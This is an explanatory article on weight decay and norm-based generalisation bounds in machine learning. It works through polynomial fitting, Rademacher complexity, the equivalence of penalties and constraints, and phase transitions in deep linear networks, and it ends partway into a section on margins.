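# Weight decay and norm bounds: regularisation as a limit on what a model can learn, and how far this explains generalisation

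## Hypothesis classes, generalisation and weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all of a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by a small fraction at each training step. Practitioners use it because it often lowers the model's error on data outside the training set. One explanation comes from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when success on a sample carries over to new cases. According to this explanation, small weights restrict the model to a smaller set of functions, which makes it less able to fit accidental patterns in the sample.

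### Ten noisy points

Gardos (2026), in *Generalization*, uses a standard example from a textbook by Christopher Bishop. It has ten values of x, equally spaced between 0 and 1, and each label y is sin(2πx) plus random noise. The task is to predict y from x with a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w_k·xᵏ. Least squares finds the weights w that minimise the average squared error on the ten points.

The hypothesis class is the set of functions from which a learning method picks its answer. Here it is the set of all polynomials of degree at most k; call it H. Let n be the number of training examples, and let ℓ be a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Any function f then has a training error R̂ and a population error R:

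R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The expectation E is taken over fresh examples from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f). Practitioners can't compute R exactly because they don't know the source's full distribution, so they estimate it by the average loss on a test set of examples kept out of training.

A straight line (k = 1) cannot follow a sine wave up and down, so both errors are high and the gap between them is small. A cubic (k = 3) follows it fairly well. At k = 9 the polynomial has ten weights, and exactly one such polynomial passes through any ten points with different x values. The training error is therefore zero, and the curve fits the noise in the labels too. The training error would also be zero if the ten labels were random numbers, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is close to the sine wave.

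Each class contains the smaller ones. Every cubic is also a polynomial of degree 9 with six of its weights at zero, so a larger class can only lower the best training error or leave it unchanged. But we cannot tell from the training error alone whether an improvement came from fitting the pattern or the noise. According to *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, a low training error in a class that can fit arbitrary labels does not guarantee a low population error, though it does not imply a high one either.

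We can measure the size of a class by the number of weights or, as the same chapter mentions, by the range of values they may take. The polynomial example suggests why the range might matter. On the interval from 0 to 1, the high powers of x look much alike, so a curve that passes through every noisy point needs huge weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, the weights of a polynomial that overfits reach the millions and beyond. Restricting degree-9 polynomials to small weights excludes those curves without reducing the number of weights.

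### A bound for every function at once

If someone chooses a function before seeing any data, its training error is a fair estimate of its population error, typically off by something of order 1/√n for n training examples. A learning method chooses its function after seeing the data, so the training error is low partly by luck and is no longer a fair estimate. Uniform convergence means that training and population error are close for every function in a class at once, so they are close for whichever function the method picks from that class.

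How close they are depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which is how well the best function in the class can match random plus-or-minus-one labels, on average:

Rad(H) = E_σ [ sup over f in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and "sup" stands for the largest value that any function in H attains or approaches. Computing the whole expression amounts to tossing a coin for each training input, finding the function in H that agrees best with the tosses, and averaging that agreement over all possible tosses. A class with a single function scores 0, since on average that function agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees.

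Suppose the task is to classify the ten points, and a polynomial's prediction is its sign. Polynomials of degree 0 are constants, so they can only predict all plus or all minus, and their best agreement averages 0.246 over the 1,024 possible sign patterns. Polynomials of degree 9 can produce every pattern, so their average is 1, the maximum.

Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, proves the general bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every f in H satisfies

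R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2·E[Rad(ℓ∘H)] + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here ℓ∘H is the class of losses, with one function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for each f in H, and the expectation is over training sets. The population error is at most the training error, plus twice the average complexity of the class, plus an allowance for an unlucky sample. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 that allowance is below 0.007, so at such sizes the bound on the gap between population and training error depends almost entirely on the complexity term. If the loss never changes more than M times as fast as the prediction, then Rad(ℓ∘H) is at most M·Rad(H), so it is enough to bound the complexity of H itself.

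To prove the bound, Sutherland first replaces the population error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n examples, called a "ghost sample". This can only raise the average of the worst gap in the class. Each real example and its ghost partner come from the same source, so swapping them leaves that average unchanged but flips the sign of the pair's contribution to the gap. Swapping pairs at random therefore introduces the random signs σᵢ. Treating the two samples separately then gives two copies of the complexity, hence the factor of 2. Changing one training example moves the worst gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the worst gap exceeds its average by no more than the allowance.

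An error bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the maximum possible error. This happens with the degree-9 classifiers. If a wrong answer counts as loss 1 and a right one as loss 0, the class of losses contains every pattern of zeros and ones on the ten points. Its Rademacher complexity is then ½, and the bound on the error is at least 1, which no classifier's error can exceed. Sutherland reaches the same conclusion for the class of all possible classifiers. A vacuous bound is still true, and the function may predict very well, but the bound gives no reason to expect that.

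Shrinking H lowers the complexity term of the bound but may raise the training error, because the smaller class may exclude the functions that fit the training data best. Any benefit from the restriction depends on which change is larger.

### Networks and the size of a matrix

In a polynomial the weights multiply fixed powers of x. In a neural network they also shape the features. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, write a layered feedforward network, one in which signals run only from input to output, as

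f(x) = W_L ReLU(W_{L−1} ReLU(… ReLU(W₁x)))

Each W is a weight matrix, and each of its rows holds the weights that one unit uses to sum the outputs of the previous layer. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), acts on each sum separately and replaces negative values with zero. The depth L is the number of weight matrices, and the width is the number of units in a layer. The hypothesis class of such an architecture is the set of all functions it can compute with some setting of the weights.

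A norm measures the size of weights, and there are several norms for matrices. As an example, let A be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

The Euclidean norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first column of A, (3, 4), has Euclidean norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The Frobenius norm applies the same formula to all the entries of a matrix. For A it is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A stretches vectors most along the direction (1, 1), which it sends to (3, 9). The length grows from √2 to √90, so the spectral norm is √45, or about 6.71. A sends the perpendicular vector (1, −1) to (3, −1), stretching it by only √5. The squares of these two factors, 45 and 5, add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norm depends on the stretching in every direction, while the spectral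 norm is only the largest factor.

Weight decay acts on the first kind of size, because the sum of the squared Frobenius norms over all layers equals the squared Euclidean norm of all the weights taken as one vector.

### Weight decay as a training step

Let w be that list, and let R̂(w) be the training error of the network with weights w. A penalty is a term added to the training loss that makes some parameter values more costly. The squared-norm penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient with a step size η, the learning rate. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so a step on the penalised loss is

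w ← w − η(∇R̂(w) + λw)

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇R̂(w)

The second line collects terms and shows why the method is called weight decay. Each step multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) and then takes the usual gradient step on the training error. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 the factor is 0.999, and a weight that does not affect the training error falls to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. The equality holds only for plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser common in deep learning, rescales the gradient of each weight separately. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient too, so different weights decay at different rates. A variant called AdamW avoids this by applying the factor (1 − ηλ) directly to the weights.

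Dive into Deep Learning includes a small experiment on a linear model with 200 weights, 300 training examples and substantial noise. The loss is half the squared error. The true weights have a loss of 0.5, and a constant prediction that ignores the inputs has a loss of 1.5. Four runs without a penalty, one in each of four software frameworks, reduced the training loss to 0.2–0.3, well below that of the true weights, but ended with losses between 1.08 and 1.80 on fresh data. With weight decay at λ = 1/3, the four runs ended with losses between 0.75 and 1.04 on fresh data. The norm of the learned weights fell from about 2 to about 1.2, below the true weights' norm of about 1.4.

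Stopping the runs without a penalty at the right moment would have worked about as well as using one, because their losses reached 0.81 to 1.03 after two or three passes through the data before rising again. The penalty's advantage was that it removed the need to work out when to stop.

Early stopping is an example of implicit regularisation, where the training procedure favours some solutions without an added term in the loss. Weight decay is explicit regularisation because it adds a penalty. A model trained with λ = 0 may already be implicitly regularised, and any claim about the effect of weight decay has to take this into account.

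### From integral equations to neural networks

The penalty predates its use in networks. Tikhonov (1963), in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, addressed problems whose solutions are not unique or change greatly with tiny errors in the data. A typical case, according to *Tikhonov-Phillips regularization* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, is an integral equation in which one observes a smoothed version of a function and wants to recover the function. Tikhonov's method balances fitting the data against keeping the norm of the solution small.

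Statisticians met the same instability in regression. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, studied data whose input variables overlap heavily, where least squares tends to give coefficients that are far too large. Hoerl had suggested a remedy in 1962, which replaces the least-squares answer (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy with (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the matrix of inputs, y the vector of labels, I the identity matrix and k a small positive number. A squared-norm penalty gives the same answer, and Hoerl and Kennard noted that it is also the best fit among coefficient vectors of one fixed length. They proved that some k > 0 always brings the estimate closer to the true coefficients, on average, than least squares does. The estimate becomes biased towards zero, but its variance drops faster than the bias grows, at least for small k. However, the range of k for which they proved this depends on the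 noise and the true coefficients, which the analyst does not know.

In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) set out to explain why weight decay can help neural networks, an observation they credited to Geoffrey Hinton in 1987. They described weight decay as a constraint that reduces a network's complexity. For a linear network, they proved that weight decay removes any part of the weights that the training data do not constrain, and that a decay of the right strength suppresses some of the noise in the labels. They also tested a network of about 8,400 weights on NetTalk, a task of turning English spelling into speech sounds, with 400 to 5,000 training words and 1,000 test words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on the test words, but it lowered the share of wrong sounds by less. For nonlinear networks, Krogh and Hertz acknowledged that nobody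 can prove in general that the smallest weights are the best choice, and they appealed to Ockham's razor instead.

*Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, also from 1991, treated weight decay as one way to build a series of classes of falling VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. But the known limits on the VC dimension of networks grew with the number of weights. Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), had found that a threshold network with W weights needs W/ε examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, to guarantee an error of ε. That is about ten examples per weight for an error of 10%, but networks often did well with far fewer.

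Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …* (1996), offered a way out: how large the weights are can matter more than how many there are. Bartlett took networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs flatten out at both ends, and supposed that the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most A. Such a network's error rate on new data exceeds the share of training examples that it fails to classify correctly by a clear distance by at most about

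(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(log d / n)

where d is the number of inputs and c a constant, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of units does not appear at all. Bartlett concluded that the result supports weight decay and early stopping, since both keep weights small. The support is looser than it sounds, however. The theorem limits a sum of absolute values at each unit, while weight decay penalises squares over the whole network. The exponent is also 3 for two layers and 55 for ten, so for a deep network the bound is vacuous unless the weights are tiny or the training set enormous.

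In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues were still asking what weight decay and similar methods do to "the induced hypothesis class and its capacity". Answering that would not settle whether weight decay improves test error because it shrinks the class. Weight decay makes weights smaller, a class with smaller weights has lower complexity, and test error often falls, but the improvement could still come from something else, such as a change in the path that training takes.

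## When a penalty is the same as a constraint

Bounds from learning theory apply to a class of functions, such as all linear models whose weights have norm at most B. Weight decay penalises large weights but sets no such limit, so the weights can still be large if that lowers the training error enough. Treating weight decay as a restriction on the class is therefore justified only when the penalty and a limit lead to the same weights.

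The two problems are

minimise R̂(w) + λ‖w‖² over all w

minimise R̂(w) over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B

Leaving out the earlier factor of ½ only rescales λ. Mathematicians call the penalised problem Tikhonov regularisation and the constrained one Ivanov regularisation. *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019) lists a third form, Morozov regularisation, which minimises the norm subject to a limit on the training error. It suits problems where the analyst knows roughly how noisy the data are.

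### From the penalty to the constraint and back

Suppose w_λ minimises the penalised loss, and let B be its norm. For any w in the norm ball of radius B,

R̂(w_λ) + λB² ≤ R̂(w) + λ‖w‖² ≤ R̂(w) + λB²

The left inequality holds because w_λ minimises the penalised loss, and the right one because ‖w‖ ≤ B. Cancelling λB² leaves R̂(w_λ) ≤ R̂(w), so no w in the ball fits the training data better than w_λ. The argument does not depend on the shape of the loss, so it also holds for deep networks, provided that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss.

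Going from the constraint to the penalty requires a convex loss, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The squared error of a linear model is convex in the weights. Let the trade-off curve v(s) be the lowest training error among weights with ‖w‖² ≤ s. It never increases as s grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller ones. It is also convex, because if w₁ is the best choice for s₁ and w₂ for s₂, their midpoint has a squared norm of at most (s₁ + s₂)/2 and a training error of at most (v(s₁) + v(s₂))/2, and the corresponding bounds hold for any other weighted average.

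At any s above zero, a convex curve has a supporting line, a straight line that touches the curve there and never runs above it. Let −λ be the slope of the supporting line at s = B². Then every w satisfies

R̂(w) ≥ v(‖w‖²) ≥ v(B²) − λ(‖w‖² − B²)

and therefore R̂(w) + λ‖w‖² ≥ v(B²) + λB². The solution of the constrained problem has training error v(B²) and a squared norm of at most B², so its penalised loss is no higher than the right-hand side. No other w can do better, so it also solves the penalised problem.

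This λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which measures how fast the training error would fall if the squared radius grew. If the ball already contains a minimiser of the training error alone, the limit has no effect and λ is zero. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) excludes that case and proves the equivalence for any convex loss and any convex measure of size. Versions of the result by Vasin and Ivanov date from around 1970, but *A Variational View on Statistical Multiscale Estimation* (2021) remarks that an accessible reference is hard to find.

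### Ridge regression with two weights

Take two training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), with labels 2 and 1. In matrix form X = diag(2, 0.5) and y = (2, 1), and the ridge loss ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖² is

(2 − 2w₁)² + (1 − 0.5w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Without a penalty, w = (1, 2) fits both labels exactly and has norm 2.236. With a penalty, setting the derivatives to zero gives

w₁ = 4/(4 + λ)

w₂ = 0.5/(0.25 + λ)

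At λ = 1 the weights are (0.8, 0.4), with norm √0.8 ≈ 0.894 and a squared error of 0.8. By the argument above, no other weights with norm up to 0.894 fit better. Shrinking (1, 2) evenly to the same norm, for instance, gives (0.4, 0.8) and a squared error of 1.8. The penalty shrinks the first weight by 20% and the second by 80%. The second input is small, so w₂ must be large to affect the prediction much, and a large w₂ adds a lot to the penalty.

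Those two fractions add up to the effective degrees of freedom. In general, if d₁, d₂, … are the factors by which X stretches perpendicular directions, the total is

df(λ) = Σᵢ dᵢ²/(dᵢ² + λ)

Each term is also the amount by which a fitted value moves when its own label moves by one unit. At λ = 0 each fitted value moves by the full unit, so the total is 2. At λ = 1 the total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The model still has two nonzero weights, but this total is the same as for a model with one unpenalised weight.

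If the second label changes from 1 to 2, the same λ gives weights (0.8, 0.8), whose norm is 1.131. The degrees of freedom are still 1, because they depend only on the inputs and λ, but the radius of the ball has grown by about a quarter. Keeping the radius at 0.894 would take a λ of about 1.6. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes weight decay as keeping ‖w‖² below r² for "some radius r". The book has to leave the radius unspecified because, although a given λ matches some radius for each dataset, that radius depends on the labels, so λ does not fix a hypothesis class in advance.

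The penalty does put a ceiling on the norm if the labels have a known range. Setting all weights to zero gives a penalised loss of ‖y‖², and the minimiser's loss can't be higher, so λ‖w‖² ≤ ‖y‖². For the two sets of labels, the ceilings on the norm are 2.24 and 2.83, each 2.5 times the actual norm. A bound based on these ceilings would be valid but looser than necessary.

### A radius chosen after seeing the data

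A bound proved for a radius fixed in advance is not valid if the radius is instead set to the norm measured after training with some λ. The bound for any one radius can fail on up to a fraction δ of possible training sets, and different radii may fail on different ones. If the radius depends on the data, it could be one whose bound fails on that training set.

Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out in the 1970s, solves this with a series of nested classes. The k-th ball has radius 2ᵏ⁻¹ (1, 2, 4 and so on), and its bound may fail with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)). The chance that at least one bound fails is no greater than the sum of these probabilities (the union bound), which is δ. So all the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and we can train first and then use the bound for the smallest ball that contains the weights.

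This has two costs. The allowance for an unlucky sample grows from √(log(1/δ) / 2n) to

√(log(k(k + 1)/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a weight norm just below 512, which falls in the tenth ball, the allowance rises from 0.0068 to 0.0096. The chosen ball may also be almost twice as wide as necessary. For a linear model, this can almost double the complexity term, because doubling every function in a class doubles its Rademacher complexity. With a finer grid, where each radius is 10% larger than the last, the ball is at most 10% too wide, and the allowance at a norm of 512 is still only 0.0114.

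Depth makes the finer grid more important. Doubling every weight matrix in a ReLU network of depth L multiplies its output by 2ᴸ, which is 1,024 for ten layers. With steps of 10%, the factor is 2.6. Even so, letting the data choose the radius adds only modestly to the bound. If a norm bound is vacuous, the likely reason is the complexity of the ball itself.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same method to linear classifiers. It sorts them into classes by the margin γ they must achieve, with 1/γ² = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the required score is 1, the nearest points lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a smaller distance corresponds to a larger ball of weights.

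Structural risk minimisation chooses the ball and the weights together to make the bound as low as possible, rather than only checking a finished model. In *Tikhonov, Ivanov and Morozov Regularization for Support Vector Machine Learning*, Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2016) showed how to do this for the constrained problem with software written for the penalised one. The constraint is the natural form for the theory, but, as they recount, Vapnik soon recommended the penalty because it was easier to optimise. Their proof that the two forms agree needs milder conditions on the loss than Vapnik's.

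People usually try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The union bound covers this choice too, without using the norm. With 20 values of λ and 10,000 held-out examples, the population error of the chosen model exceeds its held-out error by at most 0.0195, with probability 99%.

### Three weights multiplied together

In a deep network the weights multiply one another, and the loss is no longer convex in them. The smallest example in which the equivalence breaks has three weights a, b and c, whose product should equal 1. It is a linear network with two hidden layers of one unit each, trained on a single example:

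(1 − abc)² + λ(a² + b² + c²)

For a given positive product, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, and a negative product only makes the fit worse. So we can set a = b = c = t, with t ≥ 0, and write p = t³ for the product. The penalised loss and its slope are

F(t) = (1 − t³)² + 3λt²

F′(t) = 6t(t⁴ − t + λ)

The slope is zero at t = 0, where the loss is 1, and wherever λ = t − t⁴. Substituting this value of λ into F gives the loss at any other stationary point in terms of its product:

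F = 1 + p − 2p² = 1 + p(1 − 2p)

This is below 1 only if p is greater than 1/2. A product between 0 and 1/2 therefore has a higher penalised loss than setting all three weights to zero. At p = 1/2 the two losses are equal, with t ≈ 0.794 and λ = t(1 − t³) = t/2 ≈ 0.397. As λ falls below 0.397, the best product jumps from 0 to 1/2, and then rises smoothly towards 1 as λ goes to zero.

A constraint has no such gap. If the sum of squares may be at most s, the best product is (s/3)^(3/2) for any s up to 3. Setting s = 1.344, a radius of 1.16, gives a product of 0.3, but no λ makes those weights the global minimiser of the penalised loss.

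The proof for convex losses fails here because the trade-off curve, v(s) = (1 − (s/3)^(3/2))², is not convex. Three small weights multiply to almost nothing, so increasing s from zero hardly improves the fit at first, and later increases improve it much more. At s = 1.344 the training error is 0.49, but the straight line from s = 0 to the jump at s = 1.89 passes below it, at 0.467. No supporting line can touch the curve there, so no λ corresponds to that point.

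A loss can be non-convex in the weights without causing this problem. With two weights, (1 − ab)² is non-convex, but the trade-off curve (1 − s/2)² is convex. The best product is then 1 − λ for λ up to 1, so every product between 0 and 1 is reachable. The form of the penalty also matters. With three weights, squaring the penalty to get λ(a² + b² + c²)² removes the gap, because the stationary points then satisfy t³ + 6λt = 1, which has exactly one solution for each λ.

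The jump also appears in larger networks. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved that the global minimum of linear regression changes smoothly with λ. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the minimum stays at zero until λ falls below a threshold, then moves away gradually. With two or more hidden layers, it jumps. They observed the same behaviour in nonlinear networks of matching depth. As a remedy, they suggested penalising the norm raised to the power D + 2, where D is the number of hidden layers. In the three-weight example, this is the squared penalty.

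For networks with several inputs and outputs, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, found a separate threshold in λ for each independent pattern linking inputs to outputs. In one of their examples, the patterns have strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. With three weight matrices, learning starts with a jump at each threshold, and their formula puts the thresholds at λ ≈ 0.371, 0.179 and 0.080. With two matrices, the thresholds equal the strengths and learning starts gradually. A large λ therefore removes the weaker patterns entirely instead of only shrinking them. The formula assumes plentiful data whose inputs line up with the patterns, and real data satisfy this at best approximately.

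The results above concern global minima, which training may not reach. In the three-weight problem, each product between 1/4 and 1/2 is a local minimum for some λ between 0.397 and 0.472, so gradient descent can settle there. Products between 0 and 1/4 are not local minima at any λ. Zero is a local minimum for every positive λ, so training that starts with small enough weights ends at zero even when λ is tiny. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) proves that weight decay creates such a bad minimum at zero in linear networks with two or more hidden layers. Without weight decay, these networks have no bad local minima.

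### Constraints in deep learning

If penalties leave gaps, practitioners could impose constraints directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for this in *Position* when a model has to meet a fixed requirement, such as a limit on its memory use. They note that a fixed penalty can reach only points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. The gap between 0 and 1/2 is an example of this limitation.

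Their experiments concern a more ordinary difficulty, finding the right coefficient. Searching for a penalty that made half of a network's weights zero took seven training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, landed on 70%, although a finer search might have found one that did. The alternative method adjusted the multiplier during training, raising it while the average was below 70% and lowering it when the average was above. It hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to 70% while meeting the requirement.

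Weight decay is different because a model usually doesn't have to meet a particular norm. Ramirez and colleagues say that a penalty may be better suited to regularisation. Their results show that penalties are a poor way to hit a target, but not that models would generalise better with a limit on the weights than with weight decay.

Franke, Koehler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*, tested that question more directly by replacing weight decay with an upper bound on the squared norm of each weight matrix. Each matrix has its own multiplier, which starts at zero, grows while the norm is above the bound and shrinks while it is below. Trained this way, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters matched AdamW's result with about two thirds of the training budget. The improvement was tiny when they fine-tuned an image model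 on ImageNet, where accuracy was 75.52% against 75.39% for the best weight decay setting.

The most successful versions set each matrix's bound from the norm it had reached at some point early in training. The radius therefore depended on the data here too, so these gains should not be credited to a hypothesis class fixed in advance. Franke and colleagues also found that both methods can end with similar norms, even though weight decay let the norm climb higher in the middle of training and the bound limited it throughout.

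With some optimisers, weight decay alone puts a hard limit on the norm of the weights, because each step has a bounded size, as *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (2025) shows. Other methods drop weight decay and hold the norm of each weight matrix at exactly R, so that the weights stay on the surface of a ball. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes versions that use the Frobenius norm or the spectral norm. One argument for these methods, in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026), is that theory can guide the choice of R, whereas choosing λ usually takes a compute-intensive search.

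*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed weight norms with weight decay on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. At the largest size, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text to match Muon (a newer optimiser) with fixed weight norms, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. Fixed norms also made the learning rate easier to choose, because the best value varied by a factor of about 1.4 across a wide range of depths and widths, compared with 2 to 4 under weight decay.

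Yet this constraint need not remove any functions from the class. In the networks that Wen and colleagues studied, a normalisation step rescales the input to a weight matrix and then multiplies it by trainable gains, which the constraint does not limit. Halving the matrix and doubling the gains gives the same function, so the gains can compensate for the limit on the matrix's scale. The improvement must therefore come from how the network trains, and Wen and colleagues attribute it to better control over how fast the direction of the weights changes.

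## Why small weights limit a linear model

A linear model predicts f(x) = w·x, with one weight for each input feature. It has no trainable gains to make up for small weights, so a limit on the norm of w removes functions from the hypothesis class. A short calculation shows how much this lowers the Rademacher complexity.

### The complexity of a norm ball

Let the class contain every linear function with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and suppose that no input has a norm above X. (In ridge regression X was the matrix of inputs. From here on it is this number.) Give each training input a random sign and call the sum s = Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. Then

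Rad = (1/n) E[ sup over ‖w‖ ≤ B of w·s ]

= (B/n) E‖s‖

≤ (B/n) √(E‖s‖²)

= (B/n) √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²)

≤ BX/√n

The first line is the definition with the sum moved inside the dot product. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since w·s is largest when w points along s and has the full length B. The third uses the fact that an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. The fourth comes from expanding ‖s‖² into the products σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). When i and j differ, σᵢσⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so these cross terms average to zero and only the squared lengths remain. The last line replaces each length by its maximum, X.

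The number of weights does not appear in this bound. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked the bound by computer, along with the general result that uses complexity to bound test error.

With B = 10, X = 1 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.1. The sum s is a random walk of 10,000 steps, each of length at most 1, and such a walk typically ends within about 100 of its start, however many dimensions it has. When all the inputs have norm X, the bound is also close to the true complexity. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) proved in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* that the complexity is then at least about 71% of BX/√n.

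Without a limit on the norm, a linear classifier with a million weights can produce any labels on 10,000 linearly independent inputs, so a bound for the whole class is vacuous. The classical parameter-counting bound, which Bartlett and Mendelson's *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002) takes as its starting point, grows like √(d/n) for d weights. The norm bound replaces d with B²X². Constants aside, a model with a million weights and BX = 10 therefore gets the same bound as the classical one gives for a model with 100 weights.

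### Infinitely many features

A linear model's inputs can be features computed from the raw data. For example, a polynomial of degree 9 is linear in the ten features 1, x, x², …, x⁹. For x between 0 and 1, this feature vector has norm at most √10, so with ten training points the bound BX/√n equals B, the limit on the norm of the weights. The polynomials that pass through every noisy point have weights in the millions, so the bound is too large to be useful for them.

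Kernel methods extend the idea to feature vectors too long to write down. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that equals the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′, so a program can work with the features without ever listing them. The model is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), and its squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The derivation above used only inner products, so it carries over unchanged. Bartlett and Mendelson's version, in the notation used here, is

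Rad ≤ (B/n) √(Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ))

The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2r²), has infinitely many features, but k(x, x) is always 1. The complexity is therefore at most B/√n, the same bound as for a linear model on inputs of norm 1.

An infinite dimension is thus no obstacle, but the norm still has to be small. If the width r is tiny, any two training inputs have nearly perpendicular feature vectors, and fitting labels of ±1 takes a norm of about √n whether the labels are real or random. The bound on the complexity is then about 1. A wider kernel can fit labels that vary smoothly with a much smaller norm, while random labels remain expensive. The bound is informative only when the kernel suits the task in this sense. (Some kernel models predict well even after fitting noisy labels exactly, and this bound does not explain why.)

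### The problem of scale in classification

Suppose the 10,000 training inputs xᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with random labels σᵢ = ±1, and let s = Σσᵢxᵢ. The weight vector w = 0.1·s has norm 10 and gives each example a score of 0.1σᵢ. No function in the ball of radius 10 agrees better with the labels on average, so the complexity is 0.1. But every score has the correct sign, so a function in this ball can fit random labels perfectly if only the signs count.

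Multiplying w by a positive constant scales its norm and every score but changes no decision, so any linear classifier has an equivalent with an arbitrarily small norm. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that a norm is therefore uninformative about the error rate unless it is related to the scale of the outputs. The general bound can't be applied directly to the error rate either, because its factor M limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction, and a loss that jumps from 1 to 0 as the score crosses zero has no finite M.

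The margin supplies the missing scale. It is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. For two classes with labels y = ±1 and a single score w·x, it reduces to y(w·x). Fix a value γ > 0 and replace the jump with a ramp, a loss that is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at γ. The slope of the ramp is 1/γ, so M = 1/γ. The ramp is never below the jump, and it never exceeds a loss that charges 1 for every margin below γ. Putting these facts into the general bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w in the ball,

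error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2BX/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Doubling the weights now doubles both B and γ, so B/γ is unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies this ratio as the relevant quantity for generalisation. If B equals the norm of w, γ/B is the distance from the decision boundary to an example with margin γ. Changing the units of the inputs makes no difference either, because it scales X and γ by the same factor.

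If BX/γ = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.2 and 0.015. For the random labels above, γ is 0.1, so BX/γ = 100 and the middle term is 2. This makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for unpredictable labels.

This version of the bound requires choosing γ in advance. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, prove a version that holds for all margins at once. It doubles the middle term and adds about 0.013 in the example with BX/γ = 10. Since only the ratio matters, setting B = 1 and letting γ vary gives a single bound that covers every possible weight vector.

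If every training example has margin at least γ, the error falls faster with n. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved that for weights and inputs of norm at most 1 it is then at most a constant times

log(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + log(e/δ)/n

With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.056, leaving out the unspecified constant. An earlier lower bound shows that some data sources produce errors of this order, so nobody can improve the formula much without assumptions about the data. Such assumptions can matter a great deal. *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning*, by Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, shows that the number of examples needed for a particular source depends on how the variation in its inputs is spread over directions, which a maximum norm X does not capture.

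### A vanishing penalty and the largest margin

The margin bound is lower when B/γ is smaller. Weight decay penalises only B. But if the data are separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly, a very weak penalty still leads to the smallest possible B/γ.

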